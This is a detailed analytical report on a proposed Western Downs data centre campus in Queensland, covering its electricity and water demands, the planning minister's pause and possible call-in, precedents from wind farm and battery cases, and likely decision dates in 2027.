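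Electricity supply contracts could change the emissions estimate more than any refinement of the method. Matching 12.6 terawatt hours a year would take more than 4 gigawatts of new wind farms, assuming they produced a third of their maximum output on average, plus storage for calm periods. If Zerra DC or Anthropic paid for that, most of the 8.3 million tonnes of emissions would disappear. In The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026), Chris Briggs of the Institute for Sustainable Futures said data centres could reverse or speed up the clean-up of the power system, depending on the rules.

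### How much water the campus would use

Zerra DC plans to cool the buildings with air and closed loops that recirculate the same water. It puts daily water use at 16.5 kilolitres. Craze applies that figure to the whole campus, but w.media, which describes the documents in more detail, applies it to each building. If w.media is right, the four buildings would use 66 kilolitres a day, or about 24 megalitres (24 million litres) a year.

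The second reading is probably right. Of the 16.5 kilolitres, 10.6 would be drinking-quality water. If that had to serve all of the about 1,400 permanent workers forecast in the economic assessment, each would have less than 8 litres a day for drinking, washing and toilets. Four times as much would give each a more realistic 30 litres. AirTrunk's slightly smaller Sydney campus would use an estimated 22.4 megalitres a year, which is also close to the higher total.

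The application's figures for water use are also inconsistent. It gives yearly use as 4.8 megalitres per building, but 16.5 kilolitres a day comes to 6 megalitres a year. The discrepancy is careless but too small to affect the decision.

Even 24 megalitres is modest compared with the needs of the feedlot that the campus would replace. At roughly 40 litres a head each day, a full feedlot of 24,000 cattle would need about 350 megalitres a year for drinking alone. Replacing it could therefore reduce demand for water on this land, although cattle do not need water of the same quality.

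Construction would use more water than operation. Demand would peak at about 322 kilolitres a day, plus up to 200 kilolitres for dust suppression and other work, which gives the total of 522 in Craze's article. Construction would take four to six years. Filling and flushing the cooling system would then take 26.9 megalitres once, or about 108 megalitres for four buildings if the figure is per building, as w.media reads it. Zerra DC has proposed using treated water from gas operations for most of the construction, but the coverage does not identify a source for the water to fill the cooling system.

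### Whether the water supply is reliable

The nearest town water pipe is about 15 kilometres away, so the campus would depend mainly on rain, recycled water and an existing dam. The four buildings would have a combined floor area of about 195,000 square metres. If they had one storey, their roofs would collect about 58 megalitres in a dry year with 300 millimetres of rain, more than twice what the campus would need each year. With two storeys, they would collect about 29 megalitres, only slightly more than it would need. Either way, the campus would need large tanks for months without rain, and treatment to make the water safe to drink.

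The cooling method matters far more than the roof area. Evaporative cooling commonly uses 1 to 2 litres of water per kilowatt hour. At that rate, 12.6 terawatt hours of computing would take at least 12 billion litres a year, about 500 times the planned amount. A condition ruling out evaporative cooling would therefore deal with most of the risk to local water.

Zerra DC's estimates cover only water used on the site, and leave out water used elsewhere to generate its electricity. Many coal stations evaporate around 2 litres per kilowatt hour, although Kogan Creek is air-cooled and uses much less. If stations using 2 litres per kilowatt hour supplied 1 per cent of the computing load, they would need about 250 megalitres a year, roughly ten times what the campus itself would use. A state assessment of water security should look at water use both on the site and at the power stations.

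None of the coverage names an independent expert who has checked the water figures. Neighbouring Toowoomba is drafting a drinking water policy, but it would not provide such a check even if Western Downs copied it, because it covers only data centres on the council's supply network.

### What evidence would settle each issue

| Issue | What the developer has provided | What is missing | What would settle it |
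|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the load | Computing load for four buildings, total demand for six | Maximum and average demand for four | A corrected infrastructure report |
| Grid capacity | Connection voltages and a phased supply strategy | Whether the network can carry the load, and from when | Powerlink's connection study |
| Supply and prices | A promise to pay for the connection | Which generators would meet the demand, and the cost to other customers | Modelling of Queensland's market with and without the campus |
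| Emissions | No estimate in the coverage | Supply contracts and a decision on on-site gas | Signed contracts and an hourly emissions estimate |
| Water | Cooling method, sources and daily use | Clear totals, the source for filling the cooling system, and supply in a drought | A monthly water balance checked by an independent hydrologist |

Zerra DC's consultants could probably finish the correction to the infrastructure report and the water balance during the pause, since both are small jobs. Grid studies for a load this large often take many months, so Powerlink may not answer before March 2027 unless the work is already well advanced.

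A decision-maker would not have to wait for all the evidence on electricity and water. Zerra DC cannot draw power without a connection agreement, so the network company can limit the load even after a planning approval. The computers in the first building would use at most about 5 per cent of Queensland's present electricity, and an approval could make the later buildings depend on the results of the grid study. That condition would suit Anthropic, whose lease covers only the first stage, better than investors who are counting on all four stages.

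Effects on prices and emissions are harder to leave until later, because a connection study tests only whether the network can carry a load safely, not how the load affects other customers' bills or how much coal the state burns. Conditions on either could also be difficult to defend without a published standard. Toowoomba's deputy mayor, Rebecca Vonhoff, told w.media that until her council had a policy, it was "not in a legally defensible position" to make data centres use recycled water. Western Downs would face the same difficulty if it tried to require new power supply for the campus before the state or federal government had set a rule.

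## Whether the minister or the council should decide

The missing evidence on electricity is the best argument for taking the decision away from the council. The campus could use a fifth of Queensland's power, and a regional council has neither the specialist staff nor the legal standards to judge how that would affect the rest of the state.

Some of the arguments for state involvement support a decision by a state agency but not a call-in. An agency could decide the application under published rules, with the usual appeals. In a call-in, the minister alone decides, may consider anything they think relevant, and faces no appeal on the merits.

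### Arguments for a state decision

Bleijie argues that ordinary assessment is too narrow for very large projects. He made this argument in January 2025 in the Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice for a Development Application* for the Moonlight Range wind farm near Rockhampton, which his department had already approved. He wrote that fixed state benchmarks had "bounded" the department's assessment, and that a call-in would let him balance infrastructure, environmental and community effects. He also cited effects far from the site, such as trucks carrying 90-metre blades 195 kilometres from the port of Gladstone.

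This argument is weaker for the data centre, because a council doing an impact assessment can already consider any relevant matter. The main thing the council lacks is expertise, which the normal process might not supply. The developer of the Capricorn battery, also near Rockhampton, had to refer its application for advice to Powerlink, the company that runs the high-voltage grid. According to another Queensland Government *Proposed Call In Notice for a Development Application*, that requirement covers electricity projects within 100 metres of a substation or on land with a transmission easement. The data centre site is well outside that distance, and a data centre may not count as electricity infrastructure. The council might therefore have to decide without formal advice from Powerlink.

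The state could fix that without taking over the decision. Powerlink could give the council its connection study, and the minister could direct the council to attach particular conditions to any approval.

Glen Kelly, a government MP whose electorate includes two disputed battery projects, told Mackay and Whitsunday Life that planning schemes written before large batteries existed left councils little they could do, even when residents objected (*Local Input Sought On Pleystowe And Capricorn Battery Storage Plans*, 2026). Data centres have the same problem because Queensland's planning rules do not define them. A call-in frees the minister from the old rules but does not create new ones. Councils can fill some gaps themselves, as Rockhampton Regional Council did with a temporary planning instrument for batteries and renewable energy that took effect in November 2025.

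Cost is a more practical concern. Helen Blackburn, the mayor of Bundaberg, asked Bleijie to call in a battery project that had ended up in court. She worried that the appeal would create "unnecessary resource burdens for Council and the community", according to Renew Economy's *Queensland LNP adds third big battery to ministerial call-in list*. Western Downs could face a much bigger case if it refused the campus, because the developer of a A$32 billion project can afford many lawyers and expert witnesses. A call-in would spare the council that expense, but it would also take away everyone's right to appeal. It would be less drastic for the state to help pay for the council's experts.

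Bleijie has also defended call-ins as a way to treat old and new applications alike. In the Queensland Government's *Fresh Start for Queensland* (2025), he promised a consistent approach to wind farms whether developers had applied before or after the rules changed. He could make the same argument about the campus once the data centre framework is ready. A council may also give some weight to planning rules that take effect while it is assessing an application.

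### Arguments against a call-in

Residents' groups object most to losing their appeal rights. In 2025, Bleijie proposed to call in a holiday resort at Coochin Creek, near the Sunshine Coast. A spokesperson for the Caloundra Residents Association told Sunshine Coast News (2025) that call-ins "remove the community's right to be heard" and extinguish appeal rights. The first claim goes too far, because the minister must invite written comments before a call-in. But residents do lose their appeal rights, and with them the chance to have an independent judge test the developer's evidence.

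A developer may welcome a call-in. Somerset Sentinel (2025) reported that Rob Comiskey, a director of the company behind the Coochin Creek resort, welcomed the one proposed for that project. At Moonlight Range, by contrast, most of the local residents who commented supported the call-in, and the developer lost its approval.

An appeal would be especially useful in the data centre case because much of the dispute is technical. In court, QGC or a residents' group could have its own experts challenge Zerra DC's modelling of water or electricity. A minister can also demand better evidence, but nobody can make him. The government's best reply is that a decision affecting the whole state's power supply should rest with someone voters can remove. But voters judge a government on many issues at once, and most voters live far from Kogan.

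After Bleijie refused Moonlight Range, the law firm McCullough Robertson warned of "sovereign risk", the danger that a government's actions will cost investors money. In the firm's *Queensland approvals in the wind* (2025), Katie-Anne Mulder of the Queensland Renewable Energy Council also warned that cancelling approvals could damage confidence in major infrastructure generally. These warnings apply less to the data centre, because Zerra DC has no approval that could be cancelled.

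The concern about political pressure is harder to dismiss. Kelly asked Bleijie to call in both batteries in his electorate. In February 2026, three other government MPs asked for a call-in of a quarry proposed by the building materials company Boral at Reedy Creek, on the Gold Coast. Bleijie announced a proposed call-in the following week. Some in the renewable energy industry called the Moonlight Range refusal "highly political", according to Renew Economy's *Industry slams axing of $1 billion wind farm*.

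Councillors face pressure too, and they can respond by avoiding a decision. In December 2025, Rockhampton council's planning officers recommended approving the Capricorn battery with conditions. The councillors postponed the decision until January because two of their colleagues were absent, and the developer went to court the day after the postponement.

In the Western Downs, neither the minister nor the council is an obviously neutral judge. The premier has promoted the project, and the minister faces a large petition against it. The council was also keen on the project in September, according to The Queenslander.

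### How the 2025 wind farm pauses ended

Before 2025, orders not to decide an application were very rare. The Queensland Government register of ministerial directions and related notices from November 2019 to April 2025 has ten entries, most of them about councils' planning schemes. Only one is an order not to decide, which Bleijie gave on 16 January 2025 for the Bungaban, Wongalee and Theodore wind farms.

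The state planning department eventually approved all three. Bleijie released two of them early with further directions, and the third pause ran its full four months.

- **Bungaban:** Bleijie ordered the department to decide on 5 March, less than seven weeks into the pause. The department approved the project on 21 March, according to Pinsent Masons' *Queensland Moonlight Range wind farm project approval reversed by state minister*.
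- **Wongalee:** Bleijie gave a similar order on 4 April. Pinsent Masons dates the approval to 13 May, three days before the pause was due to end, and the developer announced it two days later in Windlab's *Wongalee wind energy project receives state development approval* (2025).
- **Theodore:** Bleijie let the pause expire on 16 May. The department resumed its assessment and approved the project on 23 June, the date given in the Net Zero Economy Authority's *Theodore Wind Farm*. Renew Economy's *Queensland LNP approves another massive wind project* put its time in limbo at more than five months.

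The official documents give two deadlines for Bungaban. In *Directions under section 95 of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), a Queensland Government report to parliament, Bleijie wrote that he had given the department 12 business days. His gazette notice allowed 20 but noted that the department's existing decision period would end after 12, which is how long the department took.

Bleijie's reasons for releasing the two projects reveal more than his reasons for pausing them. His formal purpose in January was to consider which assessment framework should apply. Two days later, in the Queensland Government's *Local communities to have their say on wind farm developments* (2025), he said the pause would let developers show they had consulted people and assessed the impacts. When he ended the pauses, he cited extensive consultation and extra information. He was also satisfied that the developers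 could provide enough detail on workers' accommodation and on what would happen to the sites after the wind farms closed.

His public statement was therefore the better guide to what would end the pause. If the same is true now, Zerra DC may do best to address Bleijie's public comments on homes, power prices and water, as well as the formal reasons for the direction.

### Earlier call-ins and proposed call-ins

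The table covers six projects that Bleijie called in or proposed to call in from January 2025 to February 2026. The outcomes are as of early March 2026 at the latest, so some may have changed. Renew Economy's *Queensland LNP calls in four-hour big battery* is the source for the later stages of the Capricorn case.

| Project | Trigger | Time for comments | Outcome | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
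| Moonlight Range wind farm | Department approved it without public notification | 40 business days | Called in April 2025; refused in May 2025 | No merits appeal allowed; developer trying to overturn the refusal in March 2026 |
| Marmadua wind farm | Developer applied under rules that required no public consultation | 40 business days | Called in June 2025; undecided in March 2026 | None reported |
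| Middle Creek wind farm | Same as Marmadua | 40 business days | Called in by July 2025; undecided in March 2026 | None reported |
| Capricorn battery | Kelly and Rockhampton's deputy mayor asked for a call-in after the council put off its decision | About 20 business days | Called in March 2026 | Developer appealed in December 2025; a call-in ends such an appeal |
| Pleystowe battery | Kelly and Mackay Regional Council asked for a call-in | Until 5 February 2026 | Call-in proposed in January 2026 | Developer appealed after the council put off its decision |
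| Reedy Creek quarry | Three government MPs asked for a call-in | 10 business days | Call-in proposed in February 2026 | None reported |

The comment periods became shorter over time, although even ten business days is twice the legal minimum.

The Queensland Government says call-ins are "used only in exceptional circumstances" (*Ministerial call-ins*). Counting Coochin Creek and the Bundaberg battery along with the projects in the table, Bleijie proposed at least eight call-ins in about 13 months. These were a tiny share of all development applications in Queensland, but six of the eight were for wind farms or batteries, so a call-in had become a fairly ordinary risk for a large renewable energy project.

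### The Moonlight Range refusal

Moonlight Range is the only project in the table with a final decision, and it shows how much freedom a call-in gives the minister. In the Queensland Government's *Decision Notice* (2025), Bleijie accepted advice that the wind farm, with conditions, met the state benchmarks used for its original approval. But he considered those benchmarks outdated and gave that finding "limited weight".

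The minister relied on a state code that took effect nine months after the developer had applied. He also found that a refusal was consistent with the intent of a community benefits bill that the government had introduced three weeks earlier and parliament had not yet passed. A council has much less power to replace the rules under which a developer applied.

Under the new code, the project failed mainly on its social impacts. The developer, Greenleaf Renewables, could not guarantee housing for about 300 construction workers in a region with a housing shortage. Bleijie also found that Greenleaf had not consulted people enough and had no agreement with the local council on managing social impacts. He decided that conditions could not solve these problems.

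The decision had some features of a fair process. Bleijie published 25 numbered reasons after his department's officers assessed the project. But he faulted Greenleaf for missing evidence, and the notice does not mention any formal request for it after the call-in. He handled the next two wind farms differently. On 9 July 2025 he sent their owner, Cubico, the Queensland Government's *Information Request* (2025) for Middle Creek and a similar request for Marmadua. Renew Economy's *Industry braces for more shocks in Queensland* described the questions as lengthy.

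Bleijie's use of public comments is also open to criticism. He received 554 comments, including 142 from local residents, 88 per cent of whom opposed the wind farm and supported the call-in. The notice gives no such breakdown for the other 412. Bleijie had mainly asked people whether the project involved a state interest and whether he should call it in, but he used their answers as evidence that the project lacked community acceptance, which is a somewhat different question.

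Greenleaf considered applying again under the updated rules, according to Renew Economy, and was still trying to overturn the refusal in March 2026. Bleijie had said of the project, "Over my dead body will it ever be approved." A remark like that before a decision could help a challenger argue in court that the minister had already made up his mind, although Australian courts allow ministers to express stronger opinions than judges.

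### The battery call-ins

A call-in can take a dispute away from a court, as the battery cases show. The Capricorn, Pleystowe and Bundaberg projects had all reached the Planning and Environment Court after councils failed to decide them. New state rules for large batteries took effect on 12 December 2025, soon after the Capricorn and Pleystowe delays. Some undecided applications became invalid under those rules, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects*. Mackay and Whitsunday Life reported that the Capricorn and Pleystowe developers did not have to reapply.

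The developers did nothing improper by using their right to go to court over a late decision. Supporters of the call-ins still saw this as a loophole, and Blackburn feared that the Bundaberg project would also avoid the new rules through its appeal.

The battery rules also moved decisions from councils to the state without a call-in. If the data centre framework treated existing applications the same way, the council could lose the Western Downs decision without Bleijie calling it in. A state agency would then decide, and the ban on appeals against called-in decisions would not apply.

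### How far the record applies to the data centre

None of the three wind farm pauses led to a call-in, so the data centre pause is weak evidence that one is coming. Bleijie also did not need a pause to start a call-in. The Clean Energy Council's *Response to Queensland Government decision to pause approval process for wind farms* recorded that he proposed to call in Moonlight Range on the same day he paused the three wind farms. Two months later he proposed to call in Marmadua and Middle Creek, neither of which had been paused. If he had already decided to call in the data centre, he could have sent a proposed call-in notice on 27 November.

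Bleijie's call-in record is a poor guide to whether he would approve or refuse the campus. The cases are few, and he chose them, probably because he already had doubts about them. Most involve renewable energy. His government won office promising tougher approvals for wind farms and has since scrapped the state's renewable energy targets. But it has courted data centre investment, so one wind farm refusal is weak evidence of how he would treat a data centre.

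The three approvals after a pause are not a reliable sign either, because Bleijie's own department made those decisions.

The minister's methods are more likely to carry over to the campus. In the Moonlight Range, Marmadua and Capricorn notices, he chose or proposed to restart the process near the beginning, when the decision-maker confirms that an application is complete. He listed rule changes since the application among his reasons in the Marmadua notice, the Queensland Government's *Call In Notice for a Development Application under the Planning Act 2016*. Cubico had applied on 31 January 2025, three days before the tougher wind farm rules began. A data centre framework finished during the pause would give him a similar reason to call in the campus.

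He has also paid close attention to where workers would live and whether the local council had agreed to a project's social measures. Zerra DC's planned village for construction workers addresses the first concern well. News outlets have not reported any agreement between the company and Western Downs Regional Council on social impacts. Signing one would address a gap that counted against Moonlight Range.

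These powers have already been used on Marmadua and Middle Creek, both in the Western Downs, and on Bungaban, which is partly there. Unlike the leaders in Bundaberg and Rockhampton, the Western Downs mayor has not publicly asked for a call-in.

### Evidence that would show a call-in was fair

The law requires published reasons, so publishing them would prove little. They would be more convincing if Bleijie addressed the strongest evidence against his decision. If he approved the campus, he would need to explain how the grid could supply it and who would pay. If he refused it, he would need to explain why imposing conditions or approving only the first building would not be enough. He could also publish the department's full assessment and any advice from Powerlink so outsiders could check his reasoning.

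The compulsory reports to parliament may be less useful than they seem. The Queensland Government's *Directions under section 95 of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), Bleijie's report on the January wind farm pause, dates from May 2025, when the four-month pause was nearly over, and its reasons mostly repeat the gazette notice. A similar report on the data centre could be lawful but come too late for anyone to use during the pause.

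Bleijie's treatment of submissions would be a better test. A fair process would consider the submissions the council already holds, without making everyone write again. He should also report the views of all submitters, including those from outside the district. At Moonlight Range he gave a percentage only for local residents. Doing the same here would leave out most of the data centre submissions, which came from much farther away.

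Zerra DC would need fair treatment too. Bleijie could tell the company which rules he intended to apply, ask for any missing evidence, and give it time to respond before he decided. He and Crisafulli could avoid promising a result in public. Crisafulli's September forecast of a 2027 opening would already make an approval look less independent, even one the evidence supported.

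## When a decision can come in 2027

The pause should end on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and the council could decide the application from the next day. If the council used all its remaining time, its decision would be due in April. Bleijie could bring the decision forward by ending the pause early, but new data centre rules could delay it by many months.

### The end of the pause

Voltgrid News noted that neither Reuters nor the trade press gave an end date. The date depends on when the count starts and which days around Christmas it includes.

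Bleijie gave the direction on Friday 27 November 2026. His January 2025 wind farm direction ran for four months "after the date this direction was gazetted", according to the Queensland Government Gazette, so its first day was the day after publication. If he used the same wording for the Western Downs, day 1 was Monday 30 November.

In 2026, the Christmas exclusion in Queensland's Planning Act removes only 29, 30 and 31 December, because the other days in that week fall on a weekend or a public holiday.

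| Dates | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November to 24 December | 19 | 19 |
| 25 December to 3 January | 0 | 19 |
| 4 to 29 January, without Australia Day on 26 January | 19 | 38 |
| 1 to 26 February | 20 | 58 |
| 1 and 2 March | 2 | 60 |

Without the Christmas rule, day 60 would be Thursday 25 February. Counting 27 November as day 1 would give 1 March. The notice could also include an end date that would override this count, but no outlet has reported one.

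### The last dates for a proposed call-in notice

Bleijie must complete any call-in by 2 March, so he has to propose it early enough to leave time for comments. He allowed 10 business days for comments on the Reedy Creek quarry and 40 for the Marmadua wind farm, from 18 March to 19 May 2025.

The middle column of this table applies if he calls in the application on the business day after comments close. The last column applies if he takes the full 20 business days that the Act allows for considering the comments.

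| Time for comments | Last day for the notice | Last day with 20 business days to consider comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days (legal minimum) | 22 February | 25 January |
| 10 business days | 15 February | 18 January |
| 40 business days | 24 December | 27 November |

A 40-day consultation would therefore have to start by Christmas Eve and would leave Bleijie one day to deal with the comments. At Marmadua, he received 186 comments on time and eight late ones, according to the Queensland Government's *Call In Notice Marmadua Energy Park*, and did not call in the project until June. A Western Downs notice would go to about 600 submitters.

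Bleijie can still call in the application if he hasn't issued a notice by Christmas, but the consultation would have to be shorter than it was for the wind farms. After 22 February it would in practice be too late to issue one, unless a second pause can extend the deadline.

### The possible paths

| Path | Who decides | Dates in 2027 | Merits appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause ends and the council resumes | Council | From 3 March; due between 7 and 22 April, unless the developer agrees to more time | Yes |
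| The minister orders a decision | Council | At least 20 business days after the order, so 1 April or later for an order on 2 March | Yes |
| The minister orders a second pause | Council, unless a valid call-in follows | Second pause ends on 31 May if it also lasts 60 business days | Yes, unless a valid call-in follows |
| The minister calls in the application | Minister | Call-in by 2 March; decision then due by 15 April, or 17 May with an extension, if no earlier step has to be repeated | No |
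| New rules move the application to the state | Probably a state agency | No published date | Probably, with some limits |
| The developer changes or withdraws the application | Council, or the state under new rules | Depends on the size of the change | Depends on who decides |

### If the council resumes

The April dates come from the council's 35 business days for the decision stage. Submissions closed on 11 November, so at most 11 of those days had passed before the direction stopped the process. That leaves between 24 and 35 business days, with Easter falling partway through. The council would need longer if an earlier step, such as a referral agency's response, is still unfinished.

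When an application has submitters, an approval normally takes effect only after their appeal period ends, as Rockhampton Regional Council's *Decision Notice Approval (amended)* explains for another project. The state planning guide *Change representations* puts the applicant's appeal period at 20 business days, and submitters normally have the same. If the council approved the campus on 22 April and sent out its notices that day, Zerra DC would have to wait until 24 May for the approval to take effect.

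A single appeal by a submitter, such as QGC or a residents' group, would normally hold up the approval for much longer. A contested case about a project this large could easily last beyond the end of 2027, so an appeal could stop the first building from opening that year even if it failed. Objectors therefore have the most power over timing if the council decides.

The council could also miss its deadline, in which case Zerra DC could treat the delay as a refusal and appeal to the court. Bleijie responded to one such appeal, filed in December 2025, with the Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice*, but he had not first paused the application in that case. On the plain wording of section 95, he could not respond to a Western Downs appeal in the same way after 2 March, so the case would stay in court.

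### If the minister orders a decision

Bleijie can end the pause early by directing the council to decide. He did this for two of the three wind farms, giving his department 20 business days to decide one and 26 to decide the other. He issued the Bungaban direction 48 days into the pause. A direction after 48 days here would come on 14 January, and a deadline of 20 business days would then make the council's decision due by 12 February.

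An order to decide would help the developer much less if it came near the end of the pause. If Bleijie waited until 2 March and allowed the minimum 20 business days, the deadline would be 1 April, at most three weeks before the council's own deadline.

Bleijie may be able to order an early decision without losing the chance of a call-in. The Act restarts the council's process the day after a further direction, but it does not clearly end the original stated period. He could probably order a decision by 12 February, see the result and still propose a call-in by 22 February. That would be awkward for the council, which would be deciding while the minister could still replace its decision.

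He could instead direct the council to impose particular conditions. This would make a conditional approval easier, such as one that held back the later buildings until Powerlink finished its grid studies.

### Whether a second pause would extend the deadline for a call-in

A second direction not to decide would almost certainly give Bleijie more time to finish the new rules, but it is much less clear whether it would also give him more time for a call-in.

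A second direction, like the first, would have to state that the minister may call in the application within the period it sets. The main argument that the minister could do so is that it would be odd for the Act to require an untrue statement.

On the other hand, the ban on late call-ins would achieve very little if a minister could avoid it by issuing one pause after another. The ban gives the developer and submitters a date after which the minister can no longer override the council's decision, and repeated pauses would take away that certainty.

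The rule for restarting the process also fits badly with a second pause. Under section 95(4), the process stops when the minister gives a direction not to decide and restarts the day after the minister "gives the other direction". Read literally, this means a second direction not to decide would stop the process for only a day. A court would probably let the second pause run to avoid that pointless result, but the wording suggests that the drafters had other kinds of further direction in mind.

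Bleijie's past practice does not settle the question. In the wind farm notice, he wrote that he could not call in any of the applications "after the Stated Period ends", which only repeats the Act. The Queensland Government's list of directions up to April 2025 does not include a second direction not to decide an application.

A second pause given before 2 March would probably renew the power, because the Act attaches the ban to each direction's own stated period. But the question is close, and if the Supreme Court disagreed, it could set aside both the call-in and the minister's decision on the campus, perhaps after construction had started. Finishing the call-in by 2 March would avoid this risk.

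A second pause of 60 business days starting on 3 March would end on 31 May. If the council then needed the rest of its decision period, it would decide in July. Zerra DC and Anthropic welcomed the first pause but might be less willing to welcome a second.

### If the minister calls in the application

A call-in could give Zerra DC its fastest usable approval. If Bleijie proposed one on 7 December and allowed ten business days for comments, he could call in the application on 22 December. Restarting the process at the decision stage would then give him until 11 February to decide. If he called in the application on the last possible day, the deadline would be 15 April. Nobody could appeal the decision on its merits, so an approval should take effect without the 20-day wait that follows a council decision.

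Those dates assume Bleijie would rely on the work the council has already done. Another round of public notification would add at least 15 business days, moving the April deadline to 10 May. He would need even longer if he asked Zerra DC for new studies. In earlier notices, he chose or proposed to restart the process near the beginning.

Marmadua still had no decision about nine months after Bleijie called it in. The same delay after a call-in on 2 March would last until about the end of 2027. The comparison is rough, because Marmadua was still at the information request stage when he called it in, whereas the data centre has already gone through public notification. The 30-day limit would not prevent such a delay, because it starts only when the last procedural step is complete.

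A call-in would make a firm refusal or approval easier, because neither could go to a merits appeal. It would also make it easier to approve only part of the campus. Bleijie could approve the first building, which Anthropic has leased, and send the rest back to the council.

### If new rules move the application to the state

Queensland's rules for large batteries are the closest precedent for changing the rules while an application is pending. When they took effect on 12 December 2025, some undecided battery applications stopped counting as "properly made", the term for applications that meet the formal requirements for assessment, according to Energy-Storage.news. Councils had already accepted these applications, but the change meant they were no longer accepted.

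The change covered applications for 50-megawatt batteries that developers had lodged but councils had not decided by that date. It also covered undecided requests for more than a minor change to an existing approval.

The government could probably do something similar for data centres without a new Act. Section 106T of the Planning Act lets it prescribe by regulation which kinds of development need a social impact assessment, and section 106U deals with regulations about pre-existing applications. A regulation can take effect much sooner than a bill, which has to pass parliament.

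The battery rules depended on whether an application was still undecided, and the council cannot decide the Western Downs application while the direction lasts. Similar data centre rules could therefore apply to it if they started before 2 March. If they started later, the council might decide first, and a new rule limited to undecided applications would not apply to the campus.

Whether the data centre rules will treat pending applications in this way is unknown. The government does not appear to have published a draft, and Constantin's account of the plan to move approvals to the state does not cover applications that councils already hold. The government could choose among at least three approaches:

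- **Leave pending applications with councils.** Western Downs would decide from 3 March under much the same timetable as before, though it might give the new rules some weight.
- **Transfer them as they stand.** A state agency would take over the council's file and submissions. It would need time to assess them, but Zerra DC would keep its place in the process.
- **Treat them as no longer properly made.** Zerra DC would have to meet the new requirements before anyone assessed the project again, and might have to repeat public notification.

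The last approach would cause the longest delay. If it included the battery requirements, Zerra DC would need a social impact assessment and a community benefit agreement with the council. No source gives a typical time for either, and Mondaq's *The standalone BESS now subject to Queensland's new social impact planning regime* said much of the system remained "largely untested in practice".

The Western Downs council has already begun preparing for the new system. Mondaq lists it among the councils that have released their own policies, and Energy-Storage.news reported that by October 2026 it had signed a community benefit agreement with the battery developer Eku Energy. Zerra DC could start similar talks now, without waiting for the rules. An agreement signed by March would save time under the battery model and might also count in the company's favour with the council or the minister.

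A quick approval might not permanently protect the campus from new rules. The battery rules can apply to approvals granted before 12 December 2025 if the developer later asks for more time or for more than a minor change. The campus's developer may not need more time, since it would normally have six years from approval to begin a new land use. But adding the two extra buildings in its electrical plans could bring the project under whatever rules applied by then.

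Appeals would probably still be possible after a transfer to a state agency, but the Act's social impact assessment provisions have their own limits on appeal rights, and the data centre rules could add more.

### If the developer changes or withdraws the application

Zerra DC can change its application before a decision. The delay would depend mainly on whether the change was minor, because other changes normally send an application back to an earlier stage. Under the Act, a minor change must not result in "substantially different development" or bring in extra referral agencies, among other tests. Correcting the electricity figures or adding a noise barrier would probably qualify as minor, but expanding from four buildings to six probably would not.

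Reducing the project to its first building would do the most to help an early decision. It would cut the planned computing load by three-quarters and still serve Anthropic's lease. Such a large cut might not count as a minor change, but many of the objections concern the size of the full campus. However, Zerra DC would need another approval for the other three buildings, probably under the new rules.

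The council may not be able to deal formally with a change until the pause ends, but the company could prepare one and discuss it with the council in the meantime.

Withdrawing would end the current application, and a new one would be assessed under the rules in force when the company lodged it. The first application took 87 days from lodgement to the close of submissions. At the same pace, an application lodged on 3 March would reach that point at the end of May, before the council had started its decision stage. Withdrawal makes sense only if the new rules would force Zerra DC to start again anyway, or if it wants a substantially different project.

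### What the dates mean for construction

The pause makes it harder for Zerra DC to open its first building in 2027, but that plan was already doubtful.

Without the pause, the council's decision would have been due no later than 25 January, unless the developer agreed to an extension. If nobody appealed, an approval could have taken effect by about 23 February. With the pause, that date becomes 24 May, so the developer loses about three months.

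The construction estimates suggest that even the earlier date would have been too late to finish the first building in 2027. The consultants expect construction to take four to six years, which averages 12 to 18 months for each of the four buildings. If work started in late February 2027, the first building would then be finished in 2028. This average is crude, because the stages could overlap and the developer could open part of a building before the rest was ready. But the first building also comes with a substation and a workers' village, so it could take longer than the others.

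On the same estimate, if approval came in late May, the first building would be finished between about May and November 2028. A call-in with a decision in mid-April could save about five weeks. A contested appeal or a restarted application would probably rule out significant construction in 2027.

The pause may delay the project by less than three months if something else would have held it up anyway. Zerra DC also needs a grid connection, and Anthropic's lease needs foreign investment clearance. Work on both can continue during the pause. If Powerlink's studies take until mid-2027, for example, planning approval in January would not have brought power to the site any sooner.

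Clark and Kaye (2026) reported in November, in *Exclusive-Australian outback data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls*, that the developer of another large Australian data centre had dropped its start date because a regulator wanted more time to work out the project's environmental requirements. Zerra DC does not appear to have announced a similar change by 5 December. If it keeps its 2027 target, it will probably open part of the first building late that year at best, and that would require an early approval, no appeal and a grid connection that is already well advanced.
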